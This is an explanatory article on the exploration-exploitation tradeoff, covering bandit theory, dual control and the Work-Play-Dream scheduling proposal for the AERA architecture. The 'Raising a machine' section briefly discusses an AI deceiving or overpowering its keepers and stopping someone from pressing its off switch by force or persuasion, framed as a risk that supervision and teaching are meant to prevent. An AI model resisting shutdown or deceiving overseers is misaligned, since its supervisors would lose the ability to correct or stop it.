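# Exploration and exploitation in general intelligent agents, and Work-Play-Dream schedules

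## The choice between using knowledge and gathering it

The exploration–exploitation tradeoff arises whenever an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose value is partly unknown. The agent exploits when it chooses the action that looks best given what it knows, and explores when it chooses an action to learn more, accepting a lower expected immediate reward. Statisticians met the problem in medical trials, and engineers in machines with unknown properties. It is now central to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The Work-Play-Dream framework, which Steunebrink and colleagues proposed in 2013, handles the problem by scheduling separate periods for serving users, exploring under supervision and processing past experience offline.

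Choosing a restaurant illustrates most of the difficulty. Suppose a visitor to a town knows a restaurant where every dinner is worth 6 points out of 10. Across the street is one the visitor has never tried. It has a one in four chance of being excellent (9 points every night) and a three in four chance of being poor (3 points), and a single visit will show which. A first dinner there is therefore worth 4.5 points on average. On the last evening in town, the visitor should go to the familiar restaurant, since 6 is more than 4.5.

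With ten evenings left, trying the new place becomes the better choice. Ten dinners at the familiar place are worth 60 points. A visitor who tries the new place once, then eats at whichever is better, can expect 4.5 points on the first evening and 6.75 on each of the other nine (9 points with probability one quarter, otherwise 6), for an expected total of 65.25. The two plans break even at a stay of three evenings.

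The visit is worthwhile only because the visitor doesn't know how good the new restaurant is. If the visitor knew that every dinner there was worth 4.5 points, no length of stay would justify going. The horizon, the number of steps or hours over which results count, matters because it determines how often the visitor can use a discovery. The harm from a bad try also matters. If a poor dinner made the visitor ill, and so scored −9 instead of 3, the break-even point would move from three evenings to fifteen. If a poor dinner ended the trip, the visitor should never go, and a longer stay would make the gamble worse.

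### Agents, bandits and regret

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a thermostat, or a program that books travel. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at each step, like the points for a dinner. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed, and a greedy policy only exploits. Many agents also have a world model, a learned predictor of what their actions will lead to.

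The restaurant case is a small bandit problem. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs, and each choice changes only what the agent knows. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, and researchers call the options arms. A single try usually isn't enough to judge an option because payoffs vary from one try to the next, as when a good restaurant serves a bad meal.

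The standard measure of a policy's performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always having taken the best option. Write m for the average payoff of the best option, Xₜ for the reward at step t, and E for the expected value. The regret over n steps is

R(n) = n·m − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ].

Equivalently, regret is the sum, over all inferior options, of each option's shortfall in average payoff times the expected number of times the agent chooses it. Over ten evenings, a greedy visitor who never tries the new restaurant has a regret of 30 points if it is excellent and 0 if it is poor, or 7.5 on average. The visitor who tries it once has a regret of 0 if it is excellent and 3 if it is poor, or 2.25 on average. The greedy visitor also never discovers the mistake, because eating at the familiar restaurant gives no information about the new one.

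Over long horizons, the rate at which regret grows matters. A policy that keeps losing the same amount per step has regret proportional to the number of steps, n. If the agent is learning well, its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, even though its total regret may keep rising.

### Patients, coins and machines

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the first statement of the problem to William R. Thompson, a Yale biostatistician, in 1933. Thompson considered two rival medical treatments and a stream of patients. The usual trial gives each treatment to equal numbers of patients until the evidence is strong enough to reject one, so half the patients get the worse treatment in the meantime. Thompson saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide the next allocation. He proposed that if the results so far give a probability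 P that treatment A is better, the next patient should get A with probability P.

Two years later, Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, described a test of this rule using a bent cardboard box lid and a handful of ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. The order in which the shuffled balls lined up determined the treatment, with the probability the rule required. In four runs of 40 imaginary patients each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The rule gave the worse treatment to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, while an equal split would have given it to 20. The average regret was therefore about 3 successes instead of 10. Treatments closer in quality were harder to tell apart. With failure rates of three quarters and one half, the worse treatment still went to 23 and 14 patients out of 100 in two runs. The rule is now called Thompson sampling.

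The mathematician Herbert Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, came to the problem from the theory of experiments. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), he imagined a player who may toss either of two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for each head. Picking a coin at random and keeping it loses, in the worst case, an average of 50 cents a toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails reduces the worst-case long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. This loss does not shrink with more experience because the rule uses only the last toss.

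Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss does fall to zero, whatever the two coins are. The player reserves some tosses in advance for each coin, making the reserved tosses rarer over time. On all remaining tosses, the player uses whichever coin has the better average so far. For example, the player could reserve tosses 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for coin A, and tosses 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on for coin B. That takes up 19 of the first 100 tosses but only 199 of the first 10,000. Because the reserved tosses never stop, an unlucky start cannot mislead the player permanently. The rule is an early case of exploration by timetable, although Robbins proved only what happens in the limit, not how many tosses a player with 500 should reserve.

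Control engineers also encountered this conflict. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced a controller that must steer a system while learning how it responds. The abstract of Feldbaum's *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) describes a mixture of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and actions that bring the system to the required state. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this division of effort with the exploration–exploitation tradeoff.

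A small example from Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a controller may have to experiment on purpose. The state of a system at the next step is a·x + b·u plus noise, where x is the present state and u is the controller's command. The controller wants to bring the state to zero but does not know b. It has an estimate μ, with variance σ² as the measure of its uncertainty. The command that minimises the expected cost of the next step alone is

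u = −aμx / (U + μ² + σ²),

where U is the price of control effort. After the command takes effect, the variance falls to σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the noise.

If a, x, μ and Q are 1, U is 0 and σ² is 100, the cautious command is about −0.01, and it reduces the variance only from 100 to about 99. A controller that treated its estimate as exact would issue the command −1, which would reduce the variance to about 1 but raise the expected cost of that step from about 2 to about 101. So greater uncertainty makes the cautious command smaller, and the controller learns less from it. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious command is optimal when only one step remains. With at least two steps left, there is a reason to probe, as there was for the visitor with evenings to spare.

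Probing is not always a good idea. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared several controllers in seven simulated two-step problems. In one problem, the best guess about b was zero, and four controllers issued no first command and ended with an average cost of 24.10. Another controller, which took the value of future information into account, did issue a first command and reduced the average cost to 18.70, against an optimum of 17.60. In the other six problems, the simple cautious controller beat the probing one, mostly by small margins. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this mainly to the short horizon and partly to what they called accidental learning, in which commands issued for control also revealed something about b.

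An agent can learn by accident from a choice made purely for reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the section *A k-armed Bandit Problem*, says that no single choice can both explore and exploit, which is right if the terms describe the reason for a choice. An agent needs deliberate exploration to learn what its ordinary work will not teach it.

### What changes for a general agent

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, call one system more general than another, relative to a set of tasks, if it performs acceptably on more of them and does at least as well on those the other already handles. Their running example is a digital assistant that searches the web, buys products and hails cabs for its user. Such an assistant faces the visitor's choice between using knowledge and gathering it many times a day, but most of the assumptions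 of a bandit problem don't hold for it.

In a bandit problem, a choice changes only what the agent knows. An assistant that reorganises a user's files also changes what it will find there tomorrow. To judge such an action, it needs a world model or some other estimate of long-run consequences, whereas a bandit player needs only an average for each arm. Rewards may also arrive late. Poole and Mackworth note in their textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* that early estimates of an action's value may then not be a random sample. A good first move can look bad because the agent did not yet know how to follow it up.

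A general agent also lacks a list of options. Robbins's player knows that there are two coins, and the regret formula compares the player with someone who always tosses the better one. Nobody can give an assistant a list of everything its users will want next year. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate exploration within an environment, which looks for better solutions to a given problem, from exploration across environments, which looks for new problems to learn from. Learning to use an unfamiliar spreadsheet program is useful only if someone later asks for a spreadsheet, so estimating its value requires a forecast of demand. Regret would be easy to compute on the tasks that did arrive, but that figure leaves out the skills the agent never had occasion to use.

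For an agent in a single continuing run, one bad experiment may lead to a trap, a situation from which it can never get the reward it could otherwise have had. By contrast, a bandit player who picks the wrong arm can pick the other one next time, and a program learning a video game can start again.

No realistic agent can work out the best balance, either. For two arms with success-or-failure payoffs, Jacko shows that exact solutions are feasible for much larger problems than researchers had commonly believed. But in the control problem above, the exact answer has no closed form even with only two steps to go. Computing also takes time, and an agent may be unavailable for work while it plans or experiments.

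Finally, when an agent explores, its users may bear the losses. The visitor risks only their own dinner, but when an assistant tries an unfamiliar booking site to see whether it is any good, the customer who may lose out only wanted a ticket, and the benefit may go mostly to later customers. Thompson's patients were in the same position as that customer. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent explore in simulation, and Jiang and colleagues say the usual reason for doing so is that collecting experience in the real world is costly and dangerous. They object that an agent can learn from a fixed simulator only what its designers put into it.

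### How much, how and when

Anyone designing such an agent has to make three separate decisions about exploration. The first is how much to explore, meaning what share of its actions, hours or money the agent should spend on finding things out. The restaurant arithmetic gives that share for a very small problem, and Robbins's thinning timetable reduces it as the agent gains experience.

An agent that explores must choose which experiment to run. Robbins's player tosses a coin when its turn comes, whereas Thompson's rule assigns each treatment in proportion to the chance that it is the better one. The difference may be modest with two options, but an assistant that can type any command into a computer has so many things to try that random attempts would mostly teach it nothing. Two agents that explore the same amount could therefore learn very different amounts, depending on which experiments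 they choose.

In a bandit problem, the timing of exploration matters mainly because an early discovery gets more use than a late one. For an agent with users, the timing also determines who is exposed to the experiments. A booking assistant that explores 5 per cent of the time could make one experimental choice in every twenty while handling customers' requests. Or it could serve customers without experimenting, then spend 72 minutes a night trying things out on a copy of the booking system, with an engineer watching. The amount of exploration is the same and the method might be too, but a failed experiment in the first arrangement can leave a customer without a flight.

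## The Work-Play-Dream proposal

*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013), by Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, proposed a timetable much like that of a booking assistant that serves customers by day and experiments at night while an engineer watches. The paper combined two lines of work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, had a mathematical theory of artificial curiosity. Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel, at Reykjavik University, had a program called AERA that learned by building its own models of what it observed, but had no drive to explore. The five authors connected the two through the idea that a real machine has to economise on resources.

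The proposal starts from a criticism of existing theory. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, provably reaches the best policy under certain assumptions, but the proof sets no limit on how long that takes. Robbins's rule for the two coins has the same weakness. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, cannot run on any computer. A machine in a kitchen has to act before a deadline, with limited power, having seen only part of its surroundings.

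### Energy, input and time

Steunebrink and colleagues identify three resources such a machine can run short of. For each one, they name the property of using less of it and an activity that obtains more.

| Resource | Using less of it is called | Drive to use less | Activity that obtains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Efficiency | No single English word | Work |
| Input | Learning | Curiosity | Play |
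| Time | Effectiveness | No single English word | Dream |

Energy includes materials and memory space, although a designer may count those separately. Time is measured by an external clock, so a machine with a slow processor uses more of it for the same computation. Input is the stream of observations from the machine's sensors. Input is scarce because a machine cannot observe everything at once and has to choose where to look.

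Using less input means compressing it. Instead of storing every image of every door it has seen opening, a robot could store the rule that turning the handle opens the door. It can't feasibly store everything, but if it stored nothing, it could only react to the present moment. In the Work-Play-Dream proposal, compression is therefore equivalent to learning, and curiosity is the drive to find observations that the machine can learn to compress better. The proposal's use of "effective" is less natural. It means only that the machine is quick, whereas in ordinary English an effective cleaner is one that gets the floor clean.

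A user can attach a limit on any resource to a goal. If a robot has 20 minutes and 50 watt-hours to clear a table, it fails if it takes 21 minutes, however little energy it uses. Within the limits, using less of a resource is better.

The last column of the table is proposed without a derivation. Play does bring in new observations, and dreaming can free time later by speeding up a skill. The paper does not explain how work obtains energy. Perhaps the idea is that a useful machine is given electricity in return for its work.

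A machine can do a task in less time by finding a better sequence of actions, which takes new knowledge, or by carrying out the same sequence faster. Steunebrink and colleagues illustrate the second way with a person learning to tie shoelaces, who knows the steps but takes ten seconds to do them. Getting down to three seconds takes practice but no new knowledge. They compare this change to compiling a computer program, which turns readable instructions into faster code for a particular processor.

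Compiling a skill takes time. If an hour of practice saves seven seconds a knot, it saves time overall only after about 515 knots, so its value depends on the horizon, as it did for the visitor choosing a restaurant. A compiled skill is also harder to inspect and correct. For both reasons, the proposal is that a machine should compile only skills that have proved useful and reliable. Curiosity helps by leading the machine to test uncertain knowledge. The machine deletes what fails and compiles what passes, once it has time.

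### Why work and exploration get separate hours

An agent can sometimes explore while solving a task, which the authors suggest calling creative problem solving. They expect two obstacles to prevent this most of the time. A machine working to a deadline has little computing power left to invent its own tasks or reorganise what it knows. An exploratory action may also take the machine somewhere that conflicts with the job, since "an agent cannot be in two places at the same time".

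That is hard to dispute for a robot with one body. A software agent could get around it by running a second copy of itself, but the authors warn in a footnote that moving play and dreaming to a copy on another computer "raises huge issues with synchronization", and eventually ethical ones. After a day apart, the copy that worked and the copy that played have learned different things, and someone has to merge what they learned. The difficulty depends on how the agent stores its knowledge, since two sets of written notes are much easier to combine than two networks of altered internal models.

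For an agent that is easy to copy, limited human attention is a better reason for separate hours. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that a supervisor can spend only part of each day with the agent. If exploration is the dangerous activity, it makes sense to schedule it when someone is watching.

### What each mode permits

Work begins when a user gives the machine a goal. The machine then uses its resources to exploit the knowledge and skills it already has. It may record surprising events in a memory buffer and use spare processing power to learn from them, but it gets no time for exploration. Work therefore still produces the accidental learning that Bar-Shalom and Tse observed in their controllers.

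Play begins when the machine is running but has no goals left, or has goals that it does not know how to achieve. Guided by curiosity, it then sets itself challenges that are new but learnable. The proposal assumes that the world has regularities to discover and is not too hostile, or else that supervision can keep the machine out of danger. Supervision here means the kind of protection a parent gives a child, such as a person standing near a delicate robot's kill switch. Even a machine in a purely virtual environment needs a supervisor, because it could spend all its time on discoveries of no use to anyone. The supervisor can interrupt and suggest a better task, which puts the machine back to work for a while.

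The second trigger for play is getting stuck during work. A robot may therefore start experimenting halfway through a job, while it is handling the user's belongings. The framework's rules allow this only if someone is supervising.

Dreaming begins when nobody can supervise, for instance when the user is at lunch or in bed. The user disconnects the machine from the outside world, so it can compute but not act. It first empties its buffers by working the recorded events into its knowledge. It can also compress what it knows and compile reliable skills. If time remains, it invents goals for the next play period, so a machine with a large backlog may finish dreaming with no experiments planned.

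Taken literally, the rule about disconnection forbids unattended work as well as unattended play. A household robot could not wash the floor while the family slept, even if it had done so safely a hundred times. The authors do not discuss this drawback, which would be large for an online assistant with customers in every time zone.

### Processes that compete for resources

Steunebrink and colleagues insist that work, play and dreaming are processes to be scheduled, not states. A system must leave one state to enter another, but processes can run at the same time, like programs on a computer, if there is enough memory and processing power. For example, a working robot that uses a spare second to learn from a surprise is already doing a little of the dreaming it will do all night. The researchers expect long separate periods of work, play and dreaming to be normal only because a machine rarely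 has the resources to do everything at once.

They also suggest that any machine with limited computing power and memory may inevitably need to dream. Surprising events arrive faster than the machine can process them without neglecting its work, so it stores them until the store is full. They call a machine in this condition "tired", meaning that it has a backlog of data, so a machine with a full battery can still be tired.

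For example, suppose a household robot has a buffer that holds 1,000 events. It gathers 100 more events per hour than it can process while active, and clears 250 per hour while dreaming.

At seven in the morning, the family asks the robot to clear breakfast and start the laundry by nine. It uses the grips and routes it knows. A new cup with a soft rubber handle slips, although the robot had predicted its grip would hold. The robot records the slip, picks the cup up by the body and carries on without stopping to try other grips.

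By nine the robot has finished, and one of the parents is working at the kitchen table, within reach of the stop button. The robot starts an experiment it planned overnight to find out how far it can tilt a full watering can before water spills. Later it keeps opening and closing the refrigerator to see when the light changes. This could teach the robot something, but nothing anyone needs to know, so the parent asks it to fold towels instead.

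At half past twelve the parent goes out and disconnects the robot. Its buffer holds 550 events, and an hour of dreaming reduces that to 300. The robot becomes active again at half past one, and its buffer is full at half past eight in the evening. Without the lunchtime break, the buffer would have been full by five. The proposal does not specify what the robot should do if its buffer is full and its users still want something. It could stop, discard old events or fail to record new ones.

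The family goes to bed at half past nine. The robot takes four hours to clear the buffer, and while doing so it connects the slipping cup with two earlier accidents involving soft handles. It spends part of the remaining five and a half hours compiling its routine for loading the dishwasher, which has worked reliably for months. Then it invents a goal for the morning, which is to lift several soft-handled objects in different ways and see which grips hold.

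### AERA and its missing curiosity

AERA, originally the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, was the system intended to put this into practice. Its knowledge consists of many small models, each of which is, in simplified form, a rule A → B. When AERA observes A, it predicts B. When B is a goal, it adopts A as a subgoal. For example, it can use the rule that pressing a bin's pedal opens the lid for both prediction and planning. When a prediction fails, or a goal is achieved unexpectedly, AERA builds new models that might explain the event. It tracks how well each model predicts, and disables or deletes the poor ones.

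AERA was also designed to compile chains of models that have proved useful and reliable. The program can translate such a chain into C++ code, compile it and link it into itself while running. It moves the readable originals to disk in case the compiled version goes wrong and needs revision. This saves time and working memory but uses more storage, a worthwhile trade when storage is plentiful.

To give the machine the curiosity it lacked, Steunebrink and colleagues proposed that it look for models in which its confidence is changing quickly. It can then test a model in which A leads to B by bringing about A and checking whether B follows. The machine would choose these experiments while dreaming, carry them out during play, and return to dreaming to compile the models that pass.

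AERA's achievements by then were more limited. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an AERA agent, S1, that watched people interview each other about recycling. After about 20 hours and 8,000 conversational turns, with a vocabulary of 100 words, it could take either part in an interview with a person. In one trial, the human interviewee deliberately took too long over the first questions. S1 had never seen this happen, but it predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted. The paper reports no errors in S1's behaviour, while *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) counts four minor grammatical errors in 73 utterances.

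This is good evidence that the architecture could learn by watching, within a small vocabulary, but it is not evidence about scheduling. S1 learned only from surprises and could not form a hypothesis and test it. Its designers had tried "motor babbling", in which a machine makes movements to find out what they do. They did not let S1 use it because they had to write the goals by hand and inject them at chosen moments. They also left the use of self-compilation to future prototypes.

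AERA is even designed not to depend on long periods offline. Nivel and colleagues require learning, planning and attention to run concurrently, because a machine in a changing world cannot wait for learning to finish before it acts. They also do not assume that the machine is guaranteed any downtime. Treating work, play and dreaming as parallel processes makes the two designs compatible, but leaves open how much a machine like S1 would gain from a night of dreaming. AERA is still under development in Iceland, now as the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, according to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*.

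### What a designer would still have to supply

Steunebrink and colleagues ran no experiment on the framework, and no later title in OpenAERA's *Publications* list, which runs to 2023, mentions it. Their claim that it supplies "the necessary and sufficient ingredients" for raising creative machines is therefore a conjecture.

The proposal includes no formula for dividing time. The machine plays in whatever supervised time remains when its users run out of requests, so the household's habits determine the schedule. It never plays if the users always have another errand, even if practice would greatly improve its work, and it plays all day in an idle household, even if it has little left to learn. The visitor choosing a restaurant could weigh the risk of trying a new one against the number of evenings left, but the trigger for play involves no such comparison. The paper acknowledges that scheduling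 is itself a burden for a machine with limited resources, which must spend time searching for models worth testing and checking that experiments will not interfere with a user's goal. The framework sorts activities into three kinds, but the designer still has to set the priorities.

The supervisor's job is equally undefined. Someone must be near the switch and notice pointless exploration, but the proposal does not specify the signs of danger, how fast the person must react or how many machines one person can watch. Suppose the household robot tests how far it can tilt a full kettle of boiling water. Once the water spills, the switch is of little use, so the supervisor would have to know beforehand what the robot was about to try.

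### Raising a machine

The comparison with childhood became more important in the group's later work. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that no proof can guarantee the safety of an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to handle tasks and surroundings its designers did not foresee. Its behaviour depends partly on its experience, which nobody can specify in advance. But they argued that the first one would start with little knowledge and few resources, like a baby. Its keepers could control what it learned and step in long before it could deceive or overpower them, so education would be the best available safeguard.

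The argument holds only for a machine that starts out ignorant, such as an AERA agent, which grows from a small amount of hand-written code. It does not hold for a language model, which has absorbed an enormous quantity of text, including accounts of how people deceive one another, before anyone puts it to work. Bieger and colleagues also expected that it would be easy to detect a machine improving itself radically or acquiring harmful skills, but they offered no method.

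Steunebrink's next project dealt with the changes a learning machine makes to itself. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI safety, recommended a grant of $196,650 for it. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, proposed experience-based AI, in which a machine makes many very small changes to itself and keeps the ones that work. They preferred this to requiring, for safety, a proof that each change is beneficial before the machine makes it. They argued that a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the world, which will always be incomplete, and that searching for provably good changes is likely to take far too long.

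The procedure resembles AERA's handling of models. The machine adds each new piece of knowledge with very low confidence, and at first uses it only to make predictions. If the predictions come true often enough, it may begin to influence what the machine does. If not, the machine deletes it. Suppose that after one accident the household robot forms the rule that blue cups are slippery. It would handle blue cups as before while it checked the rule, and would delete the rule after it had held enough of them without any slipping.

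This protects the machine's knowledge better than it protects the people around it. A rule can predict well for months and then lead to harm in unfamiliar circumstances, and deleting the rule afterwards does not undo the harm. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber recognise this difference, and rely on teaching and testing to prevent forbidden actions. Their tests put the machine under pressure by giving it a task that it can barely complete without doing something forbidden, at first in settings where failure would do little harm. The household robot might have to clear a room against a tight deadline with a doll lying in its path. If it goes round the doll and finishes late, it has its priorities right. A set of such tests would at least give a supervisor specific behaviour to check.

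Experience-based AI also relaxes the schedule. Curiosity produces goals that the machine may pursue whenever they do not conflict with the users' goals, and "nighttime" analysis is optional. The machine can then explore while serving users, which exposes them to experiments that separate play hours would have kept away from them. It is supposed to simulate the effects of a goal and check them against its constraints before pursuing it, but the simulation can only be as good as its knowledge, and curiosity leads the machine to explore where that knowledge is poor.

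In a talk the following year, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) said that the teaching must stabilise the machine's values before the machine can stop someone from pressing the off switch, whether by force or persuasion. Supervised play has the same deadline, because it depends on a person who can interrupt the machine.

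## Rules for how much to explore

Bandit theory has several formulas for how much an agent should explore, while the Work-Play-Dream proposal gives none. These formulas solve an easier problem than the one a general agent faces, because a bandit player's choices change only what the player knows. But researchers have proved how fast regret grows when a player uses them, and methods for more general agents often adapt one of them.

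### Two options and twelve tries

Suppose a booking assistant has two ways of looking for a cheap fare. Option A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and option B in 1 of 2, so their observed success rates are 0.6 and 0.5. A greedy policy keeps choosing A as long as A's observed success rate stays above 0.5. If B's true success rate is 0.9, the assistant may never discover that B is better.

The simplest fix is the epsilon-greedy rule. At each step, the agent chooses an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the best average so far. With ε at 0.1, the assistant takes B 5 per cent of the time. A programmer can add this rule to almost any agent, but it ignores how much the agent already knows. The assistant would choose B just as often after 2,000 disappointing tries as after 2. If it had 1,000 options and knew that 990 were useless, it would still pick a useless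 one in 99 per cent of its random choices.

An upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, directs exploration towards options the agent knows little about. It gives each option a score,

score = average payoff + √(2 ln t / number of tries of that option),

where t is the total number of tries so far and ln is the natural logarithm. The agent takes the option with the highest score. With t = 12, A scores 1.31 (0.6 plus a bonus of 0.705) and B scores 2.08 (0.5 plus 1.576), so the assistant takes B.

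The bonus makes each score an optimistic estimate. For payoffs between 0 and 1, and a fixed number of tries, the probability that an option's true average lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴, or about 1 in 20,000 here. Both scores exceed 1, the highest possible success rate, but the rule only compares them. The optimism is justified if B turns out to be good, and if B is bad, further tries shrink its bonus. Here the assistant would go back to A only after B failed three times in a row. Because ln t keeps growing, the assistant would later try B again.

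Thompson sampling is the modern form of the rule that Thompson proposed for medical trials. It starts from a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. A uniform prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, after an option has had s successes and f failures, the probability of a success rate x is proportional to xˢ(1 − x)ᶠ. The agent draws a success rate at random from each option's distribution and takes the option with the highest draw.

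The probability that the assistant takes B is therefore the probability that B is better, given the evidence. B has one success and one failure, so the probability that its success rate exceeds x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³. Averaging this over the distribution for A, where the mean of x² is 14/39 and the mean of x³ is 3/13, gives 1 − 14/13 + 6/13 = 5/13, or about 38 per cent. Three more failures of B would lower this to about 9 per cent.

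Randomness is useful when results arrive late. If 13 copies of the assistant consult the same record before any of them reports back, UCB sends all 13 to B, while Thompson sampling sends about 5 there.

### The cost over a long run

These differences matter more over thousands of choices. Suppose an agent has n = 10,000 steps and two options whose average payoffs differ by Δ = 0.1, and each payoff includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If the agent picked one option at random and kept it for all n steps, it would have the worse option half the time. On average, it would earn 10,000 × 0.1 / 2 = 500 less than if it had always chosen the better one.

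An explore-then-commit policy tries each option m times, then keeps the one with the better average for all remaining steps. Exploration costs mΔ, because half of the 2m tries go to the worse option. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/m), and the agent commits to the wrong option only if chance shifts that difference by at least Δ. The probability of this is at most exp(−mΔ²/4), so

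regret ≤ mΔ + (n − 2m)Δ · exp(−mΔ²/4).

A larger m raises the first term and lowers the second. To find the best compromise for a long run, replace n − 2m by n and set the derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives exp(mΔ²/4) = nΔ²/4, and therefore

m = (4/Δ²) · ln(nΔ²/4).

Here m is 400 × ln 25, or about 1,290 tries of each option. Exploration adds 129 to the expected regret and the risk of committing to the wrong option adds at most 30, for a total of at most about 160. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a more exact tuning for Gaussian noise, which requires only 677 tries of each option and guarantees a regret of at most about 108.

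An epsilon-greedy agent always makes 10 per cent of its choices at random. Half of those go to the worse option, which loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, and its greedy choices will sometimes be wrong as well. Over 10,000 steps it loses at least 50, while explore-then-commit loses at most 160, so these figures don't show which does better. The comparison is clear over a million steps, when the epsilon-greedy agent loses at least 5,000.

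| Policy | Regret over 10,000 steps | Regret over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to an option at random | 500 | 50,000 |
| Choose at random 10% of the time | at least 50 | at least 5,000 |
| Try each option 1,288 times, then commit | at most about 158 | at most about 4,110 |
| Try each option 3,130 times, then commit | at most about 313 | at most about 353 |

The last row uses the m that the formula gives for a million steps. If m is recalculated for each run length, making the run 100 times longer raises the bound only from about 160 to about 350, because m grows with the logarithm of n. Exploring at random on 10 per cent of steps loses the same average reward per step however long the run lasts. An epsilon-greedy agent can also keep its total loss to logarithmic growth by reducing ε in proportion to 1/t, but the right starting level depends on the gap Δ.

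Explore-then-commit has the same weakness, and the agent can only learn the gap by exploring. If the true gap were 0.5, trying each option 1,288 times would lead to a regret of 644, whereas trying each 104 times would keep the regret below about 60. If the designer sets m from the length of the run alone, the worst-case regret grows as n to the power 2/3. The agent could instead alternate between the options until the evidence clearly favors one, then commit to it. However, Garivier and colleagues prove that exploring in a separate block still leads to at least twice the long-run regret of the best policies that interleave exploring and exploiting. If the length of the run is also unknown, the agent can plan for a short run and start again with a longer plan each time the current one runs out.

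UCB needs neither number. A rough calculation shows why its regret grows slowly. The agent stops favouring the worse option once that option's bonus falls below Δ, which takes about 2 ln n / Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the total is about 2 ln n / Δ. With Δ = 0.1, that is 184 over 10,000 steps and 276 over a million. Garivier and colleagues give the same expression for the slowest possible long-run growth in regret, assuming Gaussian noise, an unknown gap and a policy that performs well whatever the gap. Well-tuned versions of both UCB and Thompson sampling achieve it.

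Guarantees that hold at every run length are much looser. A standard one for UCB with a somewhat larger bonus limits the loss to 3Δ + 16 ln n / Δ, or 1,474 over 10,000 steps. An agent that chose the worse option every time would lose only 1,000. For a run of moderate length, a designer will learn more from simulating the candidate policies than from comparing their proven bounds.

### The Gittins index

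One class of bandit problems has an exact solution, which the statistician John Gittins found in the 1970s by comparing each uncertain option with a certain one. The solution came as a surprise. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats an anecdote about a well-known researcher who insisted that the bandit problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

The solution assumes that the agent has a prior for each option and discounts the future, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now. A discount factor γ of 0.9 is equivalent to a 90 per cent chance, after each step, that the run will continue. An option's Gittins index is the fixed payoff per step at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff from now on and trying the option first, free to switch to the fixed payoff later. The best policy is to take the option with the highest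 index at each step.

The untried restaurant from the opening example has a one in four chance of being worth 9 points a night and is otherwise worth 3. The visitor should leave after one dinner if it is poor and stay if it is excellent. Its index is the discounted number of points the visitor collects there, divided by the discounted number of evenings:

index = (4.5 + ¼ · 9 · S) / (1 + ¼ · S), where S = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

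If γ = 0.9, the average stay is ten evenings, S is 9 and the index is about 7.6. The visitor should try the new place unless the familiar one is worth more than 7.6 points a night. If γ = 2/3, the average stay is three evenings and the index is exactly 6, which is the value of the familiar restaurant. Three evenings is also the break-even point for a fixed stay.

The option with the highest index can look worse one step ahead. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent holds a prize of 10 and can open one or both of two closed boxes, paying 1 for each, before keeping a single prize. One box contains 14 with probability one half, the other contains 18 with probability one fifth, and both are otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should open the one that may hold 14, for an expected gain of 1 rather than 0.6. But that box has an index of 12 and the other has an index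 of 13, so the agent should start with the box that may hold 18. That order yields 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the reverse. An agent that finds 14 first stops, because the chance of 18 is no longer worth the fee.

The exact result requires that an option stay unchanged while the agent is using another, and that any new options arrive at random at a steady rate. It fails for most other ways of discounting. Even for coins of unknown bias, software has to approximate the index numerically. Scully and Terenin argue that the index remains a good design principle in problems where it is not optimal, such as some kinds of job scheduling. But an assistant that reorganises a user's files changes many of its future options at once, so it cannot give each one a separate index.

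### When actions change the world

A moving agent has to reach a place before it can experiment there. Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor, where it earns a small reward for staying, and a much larger reward lies ten steps away. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε at 0.1 and two possible moves steps away from the small reward 5 per cent of the time. The probability of ten such steps in a row is about one in ten trillion, so the robot needs to plan its exploration as a sequence of actions.

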